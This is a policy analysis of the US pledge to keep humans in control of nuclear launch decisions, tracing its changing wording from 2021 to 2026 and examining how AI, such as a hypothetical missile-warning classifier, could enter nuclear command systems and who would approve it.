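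Rivals would still have to believe a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. A captain can see another ship break the rules at sea, and satellites and radars can detect an unannounced missile launch. But if a government handed part of a launch decision to software, its rivals might not find out until a crisis, if at all. They would have to rely on indirect evidence from doctrine, training, exercises and intelligence. The promise is most credible where each side already has its own reasons to keep it, and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, it may change less than a treaty limit would. Its practical value is probably that officials on both sides could cite it when a contractor or a general proposes too much automation.

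A promise of human control would struggle to pass the State Department's current test. DiNanno told the Senate that agreements have to be verifiable and enforceable, and that anything less offers only an illusion of security. New START was verifiable for about a decade, but it never had a good enforcement mechanism. A promise of human control is strictly neither verifiable nor enforceable. If the department applies this test literally, its arms control officials will have the least reason to pursue the commitments that suit AI best, and the White House will have to take the initiative.

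The Asia Society analysis describes the arms control bureau as a sensible home for questions of escalation and deterrence, but expresses doubt that an arms control framework could work for the testing and release of frontier models, because the commercial stakes are so large. Officials who understand missile limits don't necessarily know when a chatbot is safe to sell. An agreement on testing would have to start with CAISI and the companies, and the secretary of commerce, who has no seat on the NSC, would champion it in the interagency process.

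## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use

Since 2022 the United States has promised that people will stay in control of its nuclear weapons, however much software the military adopts. The promise began as a recommendation by a temporary commission. By the end of 2024, a version had appeared in both the American and the Chinese accounts of a summit. But the wording changed at almost every stage, and the changes affect what the military may automate.

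### From a commission to the Nuclear Posture Review

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for 2019 to advise on keeping the country's lead in AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission was generally sceptical of arms control, and its final report, in 2021, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. But *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of that report, recommended a clear public statement that only humans may authorise nuclear use. The commission wanted the statement included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, and wanted Washington to press Russia and China for the same commitment.

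Part of the idea may have come from outside the commission. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes a November 2020 meeting at which arms control experts urged the commission's representatives to insist on human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association organised the meeting and published the article, so it had some interest in taking credit for the idea. The commission also had nuclear expertise of its own in Chris McGuire, whose career included work on Russian arms control at the State Department.

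The commissioners presented the statement as existing policy, since a Pentagon handbook already required the president's explicit authorisation. They thought saying so publicly would reduce rivals' fear of a surprise attack launched by an AI. They admitted that nobody could verify such a promise but expected it to help, because a country that trusted its rivals not to build risky automatic launch systems would have less reason to build one itself.

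The situation the commission described is what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. The commission called it a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise is worth very little. The commission noted an exception for leaders who trust machines more than their own officers. These leaders have a reason to automate regardless of what their rivals do, and a political agreement is unlikely to change their minds.

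After moving to the White House, McGuire suggested in mid-2021 that the government say it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, he recalled that defence officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He said the language slipped into the review almost because the department had "bigger fish to fry".

Officials debated whether to promise never to use nuclear weapons first or to declare that the sole purpose of the weapons was to deter a nuclear attack. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the administration rejected both options because of the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were building and the danger to allies, though it kept "sole purpose" as a goal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis, *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review*, defence hawks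 and lobbyists opposed the decisions to retire a very large bomb, the B83-1, and to cancel a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines. Each of these questions affected allies, budgets or military missions, while the sentence on human control affected none of them, at least in the short run.

McGuire was recalling his own success several years later. In the same discussion, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior director for arms control on the NSC staff, made the sentence's inclusion sound more deliberate, saying that the review's drafters and the leaders who approved it wanted it to address AI. The two accounts could both be true, since a few officials can care about a sentence that most of the Pentagon barely notices.

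In the published sentence, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and to end the use of nuclear weapons. The sentence does not mention AI, so it applies to automation of any kind. It comes near the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised launch, after assurances about missile alert levels and redundant warning sensors. A reader who did not know its history could easily take it for another assurance about safety procedures, which may partly explain why it met so little resistance.

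### Britain and France, a dropped clause, and China

Britain and France adopted the commitment too. The three governments included it in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the summer of 2022, before the Pentagon published its review that October, though Vaddi remembered Britain and France adopting it after the American review. In the joint version, the governments promise "human control and involvement" in the same critical actions, but refer to "sovereign decisions" instead of the president's decisions so that the wording fits all three countries.

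The State Department then tried to extend the commitment to more governments. In February 2023 it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles for other governments to endorse. The first version included a nuclear clause in nearly the same words as the joint paper. The revised version, which the department opened for endorsement that November, left out the clause and contained no explanation for the change.

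The department most likely removed the clause to get as many endorsements as it could. Most of the governments that endorsed the declaration have no nuclear weapons, so the clause would not have applied to them, and it may have put off those that reject nuclear deterrence altogether. The change doesn't look like a retreat from the policy, which stayed in the posture review. But the declaration committed its endorsers to further discussions about responsible military use of AI, and keeping the clause would have given them a reason to include nuclear command.

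Vaddi said it took a couple of years of work to get a similar statement from China. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments' readouts of the meeting affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi would not call this an agreement, but he considered it a win to get the same sentence into both readouts. McGuire noted that China rarely commits to anything on nuclear policy. Wider progress stalled, which *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) attributed to Beijing's preconditions, including American concessions on Taiwan.

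### What each wording would permit

Two hypothetical decision-support programs show how much the texts differ. The first is a warning classifier, which estimates how likely it is that a missile attack is under way. In a cautious design, a duty officer sees the estimate beside the underlying signals and judges whether the alarm is real before anyone alerts the president. In a faster design, any estimate above 90 per cent goes to the president without an officer reviewing it.

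The 2022 sentence allows the cautious design but not the faster one, because telling the president that missiles are coming is critical to informing the decision. The 2024 sentence allows both designs, because the president still decides in either case.

The other program is a targeting recommender, which ranks strike options by their likely effects. Military planners could check its list and remove bad options before the president sees it, or the program could assemble a single option during an attack and put it directly on the president's screen. The 2024 sentence again permits either design, while the 2022 sentence seems to require the planners' review.

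The 2022 sentence is better read as requiring more than a human president in the loop, which every one of these designs has. A contractor might argue that the president is enough, but then the word "informing" would add nothing. The sentence's weakness is that it doesn't define "critical". Someone has to decide, for example, whether a filter that discards sun glare before an officer sees the data is doing anything critical, since it could also discard a real launch.

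The texts also differ on what happens after the president gives the order. If several missiles failed and the recommender reassigned their targets to other missiles by itself, the 2022 sentence would require a person to be involved, because reassigning targets is part of executing the decision. The 2024 sentence probably would not, because the leader has already decided to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi described a similar possibility, in which a president approves one broad option and autonomous weapons already in the region carry it out without separate approval for each strike. He stressed that no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy today, and he was thinking about 30 years ahead.

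The table applies the stricter reading to the designs with the least human involvement.

| Text | What people must control | Warning goes straight to the president | Strike option goes straight to the president | Software reassigns targets after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, 2021 | Authorising nuclear use | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Barred | Barred | Barred |
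| Joint commitment with Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| US and Chinese readouts, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

The 2022 sentence also covers decisions to end nuclear use, so a system that could not promptly carry out a ceasefire order might breach it. The 2024 sentence doesn't cover those decisions, but its wording is stronger in one respect, because "control" requires more than "in the loop". An officer with forty seconds to confirm a result he can't check is in the loop but has hardly any control. The commitment with Britain and France is the best of the four texts because it combines the wider scope with the stronger word.

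None of them bans AI from nuclear command. In a footnote, the commission recommended using AI for early warning and for combining data from several sensors, partly to filter out false alarms. McGuire, who proposed the pledge, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and said the real issue was the decision to use the weapons. He therefore seems to want a narrower rule than the one the Pentagon published. Neither he nor Vaddi explained who added the words about informing and executing, or whether anyone worked out what those words would require of a warning system.

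### The vote against resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution does not bind governments, but it is strongly worded. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use on their own, and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. The preamble took note of the 2024 US–China affirmation and of the British and French commitment.

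The United States voted against it. The United Nations vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, but China did not.

The three Western nuclear powers gave their reason after the earlier vote in committee, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which the French delegation delivered for all three. They complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not the hope that AI could reduce false alarms, which is one of the main arguments for using it in warning systems. The three governments also repeated their pledge in its broad form. The United States' own *Explanation of vote* (2025) did not discuss the AI resolution and simply referred to the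 joint statement.

Opposition to UN regulation of AI may also have played a part. A few days earlier, the US delegation had called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). It also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, warning in its *Explanation of vote* of a move towards centralised global control. Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year before.

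But this can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and France voted against the nuclear resolution but not the general one. They may have disliked the nuclear resolution's opening line, which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. They may also have been wary of requests to describe safeguards in some of their most secret systems.

The vote did not change American policy, but the United States passed up an easy opportunity. More than a hundred governments were ready to endorse a standard close to the one Washington already claimed to follow, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia and North Korea. At a conference in December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human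 control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Who has to keep the pledge

No public text names an official responsible for keeping the pledge. The 2022 sentence commits "the United States", and the review sets no deadline or test for it. By contrast, on the same page the Pentagon undertook to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems, which Congress had required by law. Keeping a human in the loop falls to everyone who writes nuclear policy, buys the equipment or operates the forces. Classified guidance may be more specific.

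There is some evidence that the details remained unsettled. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended developing policy and technical criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop on nuclear-related processes. Colin Kahl, who co-wrote it, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when the department published the 2022 review. He would have had little reason to recommend developing criteria if his former office had already produced satisfactory ones. In War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such commitments in 2024, called China's statement a valuable first step but said that much work remained.

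The present administration has kept the pledge but has used two versions of it. The joint statement at the UN in October 2025 covered actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, a senior defence official gave the Washington Post a shorter version. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* quotes the policy as having "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that the department was not considering any policy to hand that decision to AI.

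The February statement is much closer to the 2024 sentence than to the 2022 one. The official was answering a reporter and probably did not mean to choose between them, but the two versions differ on whether an officer must check a warning program's output. The question is becoming more practical. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, where they help to interpret large streams of data. The broad pledge requires someone to work out which of those uses are critical to informing the president, while the narrow one does not.

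### Whether the process worked

The government arguably worked as it should. Congress created a commission, the commission made a specific recommendation, and a White House official took it to the Pentagon. Diplomats then worked on it with China for a couple of years. The Pentagon could have objected but did not, and it had little reason to, because the proposal mostly restated what it already did. Officials have limited time, and it would have been odd to spend much of it arguing over a promise that almost everyone supported. The pledge has also survived a change of president, unlike the Geneva talks of May 2024.

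The argument that the pledge depended on luck rests mostly on McGuire's move from the commission to the White House. He had experience of both nuclear policy and AI, and he arrived in time to influence a review that usually happens once in an administration. If he had taken a different job, the recommendation could easily have been ignored, as many commission proposals are. Inattention may also have improved the text. McGuire said the Pentagon was uncomfortable about drawing red lines anywhere beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, so officials might have removed the word "informing" if they had studied it more closely.

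Luck probably explains the timing of the pledge and perhaps some of its wording, while the later diplomacy was ordinary, competent work. But because nobody disputed it, the pledge was left unfinished, with no agreement on what counted as a critical action like the one New START's negotiators had to reach on what counted as a warhead. A real dispute would have forced the Joint Staff, STRATCOM and the officials who buy NC3 equipment to specify which steps need a person and what that person must be able to check.

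The same route is unlikely to work for a more demanding rule. McGuire said that people now think about this risk every day, so a new proposal would get far more attention than his did in 2021. For example, a requirement for an officer to review every AI-generated missile warning would affect particular programmes and budgets. The offices in charge of them would notice it at the first committee meeting and could object.

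## Who decides whether AI enters the nuclear command system

The pledge of human control doesn't specify which software the military may install. Many officials share that decision, usually when considering a particular upgrade. They can stop a proposal because it costs too much, is vulnerable to intruders or fails a test. It is harder to find an official whose job is to ask whether a machine-learning model belongs in the nuclear command system at all.

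### Who runs NC3

The nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) consists of about 250 systems, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They include infrared satellites, ground radars and a small fleet of converted Boeing 747s, delivered in the 1970s, that would serve as flying command posts. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

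STRATCOM represents the users of NC3. In 2018 Defence Secretary Jim Mattis made its commander the single operational commander for NC3. The command's NC3 Enterprise Center, which does the engineering for that role, began operating on 3 April 2019, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Declares IOC for New Nuclear C3 Enterprise Center*.

STRATCOM had asked for wide powers. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists them: the commander would define and rank requirements, make sure that old and new systems fit together, oversee purchases, and approve tests and operations. The early work of STRATCOM's NC3 centre looked more modest. Its director said in 2019 that it had suggested changes to the schedules and capabilities of some Air Force and Navy programmes (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM’s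 New NC3 Center Suggests Program Changes*). The service that pays for a programme still decides whether to adopt such suggestions.

The military services buy and operate most of the equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* reports an older GAO count in which the Air Force had 70 per cent of the systems. The Space Force runs the warning satellites and radars, and the Navy flies the aircraft that relay orders to submarines. Under the 2018 plan, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment would manage all these purchases as one portfolio. The Pentagon's chief information officer looks after networks and their security.

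Congress created the Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System in 2013. The council oversees the system's performance, vulnerabilities, overall design and spending priorities, and its remit explicitly includes missile warning. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chair it together. The other members are the under secretary for policy, the commander of STRATCOM, the director of NSA, the chief information officer and the head of the White House Military Office.

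The Nuclear Weapons Council deals mainly with warheads, while a separate council oversees NC3, including missile-warning software. Four senior officials take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon's most senior AI official, now supervises its main AI office and has had a seat on the Nuclear Weapons Council since 2018. The statute does not give him a seat on the NC3 council, although the secretary can add members.

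Reviewers have criticised this arrangement for years. An independent review in 2014 found a loose federation of nuclear activities with no clear responsibility or accountability. A parallel internal review recommended putting one senior official in charge of overseeing them, but the secretary chose a committee instead. A 2015 study of NC3 also criticised how responsibility was spread out, and officials told GAO three years later that the problem persisted. GAO later criticised a newer oversight body for the same lack of defined roles, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*.

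In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed abolishing a similar council, which oversees satellite navigation and timing, and making one official accountable instead. The subcommittee's draft text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would not change the NC3 council.

Most of the rules for certifying safety and security are not public. GAO cites two Pentagon documents, one on the NC3 system and one on the safety and security of nuclear command and control, and both are secret. Under the public rules, the Air Force and the Navy certify nuclear weapon systems against Pentagon-wide standards on accidents, unauthorised or inadvertent arming and launch, and physical security. For its most critical software, the Air Force has a team independent of the developer analyse the code.

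A missile-warning program sends no command to a weapon, so the strictest of these checks might not apply to it, even though a false alarm could lead a president to launch. Warning sensors go through a separate certification before their data enter the national warning network.

### A classifier for missile warning

Suppose a contractor offers the Space Force a machine-learning classifier for infrared satellite data. It labels each burst of heat as a missile, a space launch, a fire, an explosion or sunlight reflected off cloud. The classifier learned its rules and thresholds from years of recorded events, and it would replace software in which engineers wrote them. The contractor says it will detect faint launches sooner and raise fewer false alarms.

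Its output would go into the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which combines data from satellites, radars and detectors of nuclear explosions to judge whether an attack is under way. The table reconstructs the proposal's path from office to office, based on each office's publicly known duties. The secret rules may add other checks.

| Office | What it would ask | How it could stop the classifier |
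|---|---|---|
| STRATCOM and its NC3 Enterprise Center | Do nuclear forces need this, and does it fit the rest of NC3? | Decline to set a requirement, or object to its tests or use |
| Space Force programme office | Does it work as promised, at an acceptable price? | Reject the product or spend the money elsewhere |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Is the programme ready for its next stage? | Withhold approval of a major programme |
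| Chief information officer, with NSA's advice | Could an intruder alter the model or its data? | Refuse to let it connect to the network |
| Commands that assess warnings, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) | Can duty officers rely on it? | Refuse to accept it for operations |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Did the developer test the model properly? | No clear veto |
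| NC3 oversight council | Does it create a vulnerability or upset priorities? | Press its members to use their own powers, or take the matter to the secretary |
| Nuclear Weapons Council | Does it affect the warheads? | Probably no part in the decision |
| Congress | Is it worth the money, and does it shorten warning? | Refuse funds, or use a one-year waiting period to intervene |

The secretary of war could overrule most of these offices, and the president could overrule all of them except Congress. Because so many offices could object, the proposal seems more likely to stall than to pass without enough scrutiny. But most of the objections would concern need, money or security. Only the services' testers and the commands that use the warnings would have a strong reason to ask how often the classifier is wrong.

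The legal protections have a similar bias. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not spend money on a change to NC3 that reduces national leaders' warning time unless the secretary notifies Congress and then waits a year. The Space Force might therefore have to notify Congress and wait before adding an officer's review that took thirty seconds. The rule would not apply if it removed an existing review and sent the classifier's result straight to the president, because leaders would gain thirty seconds. Congress sensibly wrote the rule to protect the president's time to decide, but the rule does not protect against a faster and less reliable warning.

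The council must also determine each year whether the warning system meets military requirements for availability, survivability and endurance, but the statute doesn't require an equivalent finding on accuracy. Until December 2022, the same section required the secretary to tell Congress about any unexplained or abnormal event in NC3 within 14 days of learning of it. Congress then removed that requirement, though other reporting rules may cover some of the same events.

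The Pentagon periodically upgrades the warning system, and it could also add a classifier as one item in a long software update, without a separate programme. The council has to report to Congress on the effects of changes to the system's design, but only before the system reaches certain formal stages of acquisition. For a small update, the decision might in practice fall to a programme manager and a few testers.

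AI could also enter the nuclear command system through missile defence, because some of the radars that warn of an attack also help to guide interceptors. In its May 2026 draft, the House Armed Services Committee asked the manager of Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence, for a briefing on satellite terminals that use AI to combine sensor data and track missiles. The manager was to work with the Space Force and the Missile Defense Agency. The request did not mention STRATCOM.

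The committee asked about delay, security and testing. These were reasonable questions for missile defence, where the main danger is reacting too late and an error might waste an interceptor. If the same software later supplied tracks to the warning network, an error could contribute to a false report of nuclear attack, and the people who approved the software would have been considering a different risk.

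### Certifying software that learned its behaviour

Certification works best when engineers can say in advance what a program should do. They write a requirement, such as ignoring any heat source that stays still for a minute, and point to the code that carries it out. Testers try cases on both sides of the one-minute limit, and an independent team can look for unintended paths through the code. If the program fails, someone can usually find the faulty part. In June 1980, engineers traced false missile warnings from NORAD's computers to a single chip.

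A learned classifier also has ordinary code, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Its classifications depend on millions of numerical settings adjusted during training, and no line of code describes what sun glare looks like. An independent team could confirm that the program runs exactly as written and still not know how it will classify an unusual cloud over a missile field.

Testers therefore have to rely much more on statistics. Suppose STRATCOM would accept one false alarm from the classifier in ten years. Under a standard rule of thumb, a system that has run for a given period without an error could still have a true error rate as high as three per period, at 95 per cent confidence, so testers would need about thirty years of recorded data without a false alarm to show that the classifier met that limit. The military began deploying its present infrared satellites in 2011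 and is already working on their replacements, which will produce somewhat different data.

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, but testers can also read that software's rules. Even from thirty years of data, testers would learn little about how often the model would miss a real attack, because nobody has ever launched a large missile attack on the United States. The contractor would have to train the model on simulations, test flights, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. An enemy might also design its attack to look unlike any of these.

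Each retraining of the model would also mean repeating much of the testing. If China fielded a missile with a new kind of engine, the contractor would retrain the classifier to recognise it. The retrained model might then handle forest fires differently, and nobody could rule this out by checking which lines of code had changed. The Space Force could avoid the repeated testing by freezing the model, but the model would then slowly go out of date.

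The warning system makes the problem more manageable by drawing on two independent sources that use different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar, a practice called dual phenomenology. A classifier that misreads sunlight should not produce a matching false track on radar, so it doesn't have to be nearly perfect by itself. The protection is much weaker if one model combines both kinds of data before anyone sees them, because a single error could then affect both apparent confirmations. The proposal's wording matters a great deal because "sensor fusion" can mean either arrangement.

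A cautious certifier could also approve strict limits around the model without claiming to understand it. Conventional software could block the classifier from deleting data or sending an alert, and let it only flag events that the older program missed. The two programs could run side by side for several years. This arrangement would give up much of the speed the contractor was selling, and officers might still come to trust the flags too much. But testers could check the limits on the model with methods they already have.

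### What AI the system uses now

Public accounts of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) appear to contradict each other. At a workshop in February 2025, 30 specialists from government, research institutes and philanthropy broadly agreed that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Seven months after the workshop, Jack Shanahan wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he was familiar with the subject.

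The disagreement is mostly about what counts as AI. The workshop used a broad definition that includes older programs following rules written by people, while Shanahan seems to have had newer systems in mind. The United States already uses rule-based programs to combine early-warning data from several command centres. The workshop report says only that the country is "likely exploring" machine learning, and that it is unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Together, the two accounts suggest that the classifier in the example would be new, at least as far as the public record shows.

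STRATCOM's own statements are hard to interpret. In March 2026 its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, called AI integral to the command's whole mission, which is much wider than NC3. That description could cover software that sorts intelligence reports as well as software that reads missile-warning data. In August, at the command's annual symposium, he mentioned AI alongside new missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3 as part of one large modernisation (Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*). The same month he told an intelligence conference that AI would certainly be present in a future conflict, but he was warning that rivals could use it to speed up targeting and leave commanders less time to decide (Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*). None of these remarks identifies a particular AI program inside NC3.

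Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on military planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They thought some nuclear work continued, and gave the cybersecurity of NC3 as an example. Cybersecurity would be a natural place to start, because a program that looks for intruders on a network isn't used to warn of a missile attack.

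The age of the equipment supports their view. Workshop attendees said that much of NC3 is too old to run modern AI in operations, and those with government experience added that people are unwilling to take risks with it. Pranay Vaddi recalled on ChinaTalk that nuclear specialists have also had more pressing worries, including how many weapons the country needs and delays to their replacements. AI's low priority makes a hasty installation less likely, but it also gives busy officials a reason to put off writing rules. Those rules would be easiest to apply now, while engineers are still designing the replacements.

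AI may influence nuclear decisions through systems outside NC3 before it enters NC3 itself. Shanahan considers its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain", and worries that leaders won't know that AI has shaped the intelligence they see. One candidate is Rhombus Power's software, which predicts military events. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a strongly critical article, reports that the company won a $200 million Air Force contract for strategic decision-making software and has tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client.

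According to the article, one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That figure is almost meaningless without details of what the product predicted and whether its errors were false alarms or missed events. The article does not show that anyone uses the product in nuclear planning. But if an analyst used such a prediction in a briefing on Russian forces, it could influence a president without going through any of the reviews in the table. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options. His rule would be easy to adopt, but it would not cover prediction programs that use other kinds of AI.

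### Whether any guidance exists

The workshop's best-known finding is that "there is no existing government guidance to manage or constrain" the future use of AI in NC3. Elsewhere in the same report, the Federation of American Scientists says more cautiously that no agreed guidance is known and that the attendees, at least, knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals. The cautious version is easier to defend because the meeting was unclassified and the main rules for NC3 are secret, so attendees either did not know of any classified guidance or could not mention it.

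The public record alone shows that the stronger version was not literally true. Two months before the workshop, Congress had stated in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of positive human action. The 2022 pledge was also still in place. In October 2024 the Biden White House had told agencies, in a framework for AI in national security, not to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The new administration was reviewing its predecessor's AI policies by the time the workshop met, which may explain why attendees gave the framework little weight.

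The Pentagon's general AI policies would apply to the classifier too. Its 2020 ethical principles call for AI that is traceable, reliable within defined uses and possible to switch off. The department's directive on autonomous weapons is less relevant, because a warning program is not a weapon. Nuclear certification and network security rules cover some NC3 software whether or not it uses AI.

A tester couldn't use any of these texts to decide whether to approve the classifier. The principle of reliability doesn't set an acceptable number of false alarms, and the 2022 pledge doesn't specify whether an officer has to see the raw data or how long the officer needs to check it. Neither compares the classifier with other ways of gaining the same time, such as another satellite or a simpler procedure for the conference call, a comparison that the workshop's participants thought essential. The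 workshop's finding fits the public evidence well on this narrower point.

General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor as head of STRATCOM, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. These aims can conflict, because faster decisions leave people less time to question the software's output. Cotton did not say which would take priority.

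Little seems to have changed since the workshop. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described policy on keeping a human in the loop by citing the 2022 pledge, the statement in the 2025 act and Cotton's remarks. The House subcommittee's draft of May 2026 contained no provision on AI in NC3. It would have required the Pentagon's report on plans for nuclear forces and their command system every four years instead of every two, giving Congress fewer regular occasions to ask about AI. The Pentagon may have issued classified criteria in the meantime. If so, they could work well inside the department, but contractors without the right clearance would not know which criteria their designs had to meet.

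### The fail-safe review

In the defence authorisation act for 2022, Congress ordered one broad, independent review to prevent "cyber-related and other risks" that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon promised the review in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which called it the Failsafe Review.

The Congressional Research Service's account describes the mandate and the endorsement but includes no findings and doesn't say whether the reviewers considered AI. The mandate allowed them to, because it covers the warning system that the classifier would feed, and a model that mistakes a fire for a missile would count as one of the "other risks". But Congress wrote the mandate in 2021, when it was mainly worried about hackers, and the summary of the mandate does not mention AI.

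Even a thorough review could only have judged the software that existed or was planned at the time. Congress also requires the Pentagon to assess every year whether NC3 could keep working under a cyberattack. That assessment might find that an intruder could tamper with the classifier's training data, but the assessors would have no particular reason to examine how the classifier behaves when nobody has tampered with it.

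## Who can make the rule of human control binding

The Pentagon's promise to keep a human in the loop was published in a policy review, and a later secretary of war can drop it by publishing a new review. A firmer rule must bind commanders, contracting officers and future presidents, and the government can choose from five forms for it.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How long it lasts | What happens if an official ignores it |
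|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review | The secretary of war, with the president's approval | Usually one administration | Superiors may object |
| Presidential memorandum | The president, by signing another | Until a president replaces it | The president can discipline or dismiss the official |
| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary | Often several years | A programme can fail its internal review |
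| Statement of policy in a statute | Congress | Until Congress repeals it | Committees can complain, but a court has little to enforce |
| Prohibition in a statute | Congress | Until Congress repeals it | The action is illegal, so lawyers and officers have grounds to refuse |

A presidential order can be strict but may not last, while statutory language can survive for decades without requiring anyone to do anything. Since 2022 the government has included human control of nuclear use in a posture review, a presidential framework and a statutory statement of policy. As of late November 2026, an outright prohibition still existed only in bills.

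### The presidential rule of October 2024

Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Its full title, given in *National Security Memorandum on AI* from AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, lists three aims: American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and AI's safety and trustworthiness. A companion framework set out the detailed rules, including a list of things that agencies must never use AI to do. One was to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

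The framework's wording was close to the posture review's, but it had more force because it named AI and instructed particular agencies, while the review stated what the United States would do. The framework also kept the word "informing", so its scope was as wide as the review's. No other American text has combined such broad wording with a direct order to agencies. It shared the review's main weakness of not defining a "critical" action.

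### What Trump rescinded in June 2026

The framework lasted a little over 19 months. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. One line near the end of its third section rescinds and replaces "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". That guidance very likely includes the framework, because the Biden White House had issued it to carry out NSM-25. On paper, the instruction to agencies about nuclear use lapsed that day.

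The public text of Memorandum 11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The nearest substitute is its general requirement that AI in national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each quality, and controllability means the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". That standard is sensible for software that plans fuel deliveries but much less useful for a launch order, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

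Two other passages come closer to requiring human control. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". A lawyer could use this to argue that a program can't hold authority or give an order, but the argument would not cover a program that only advises. Another sentence makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for the obligations in the same paragraph, on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not set a general rule that a person must answer for every use of force.

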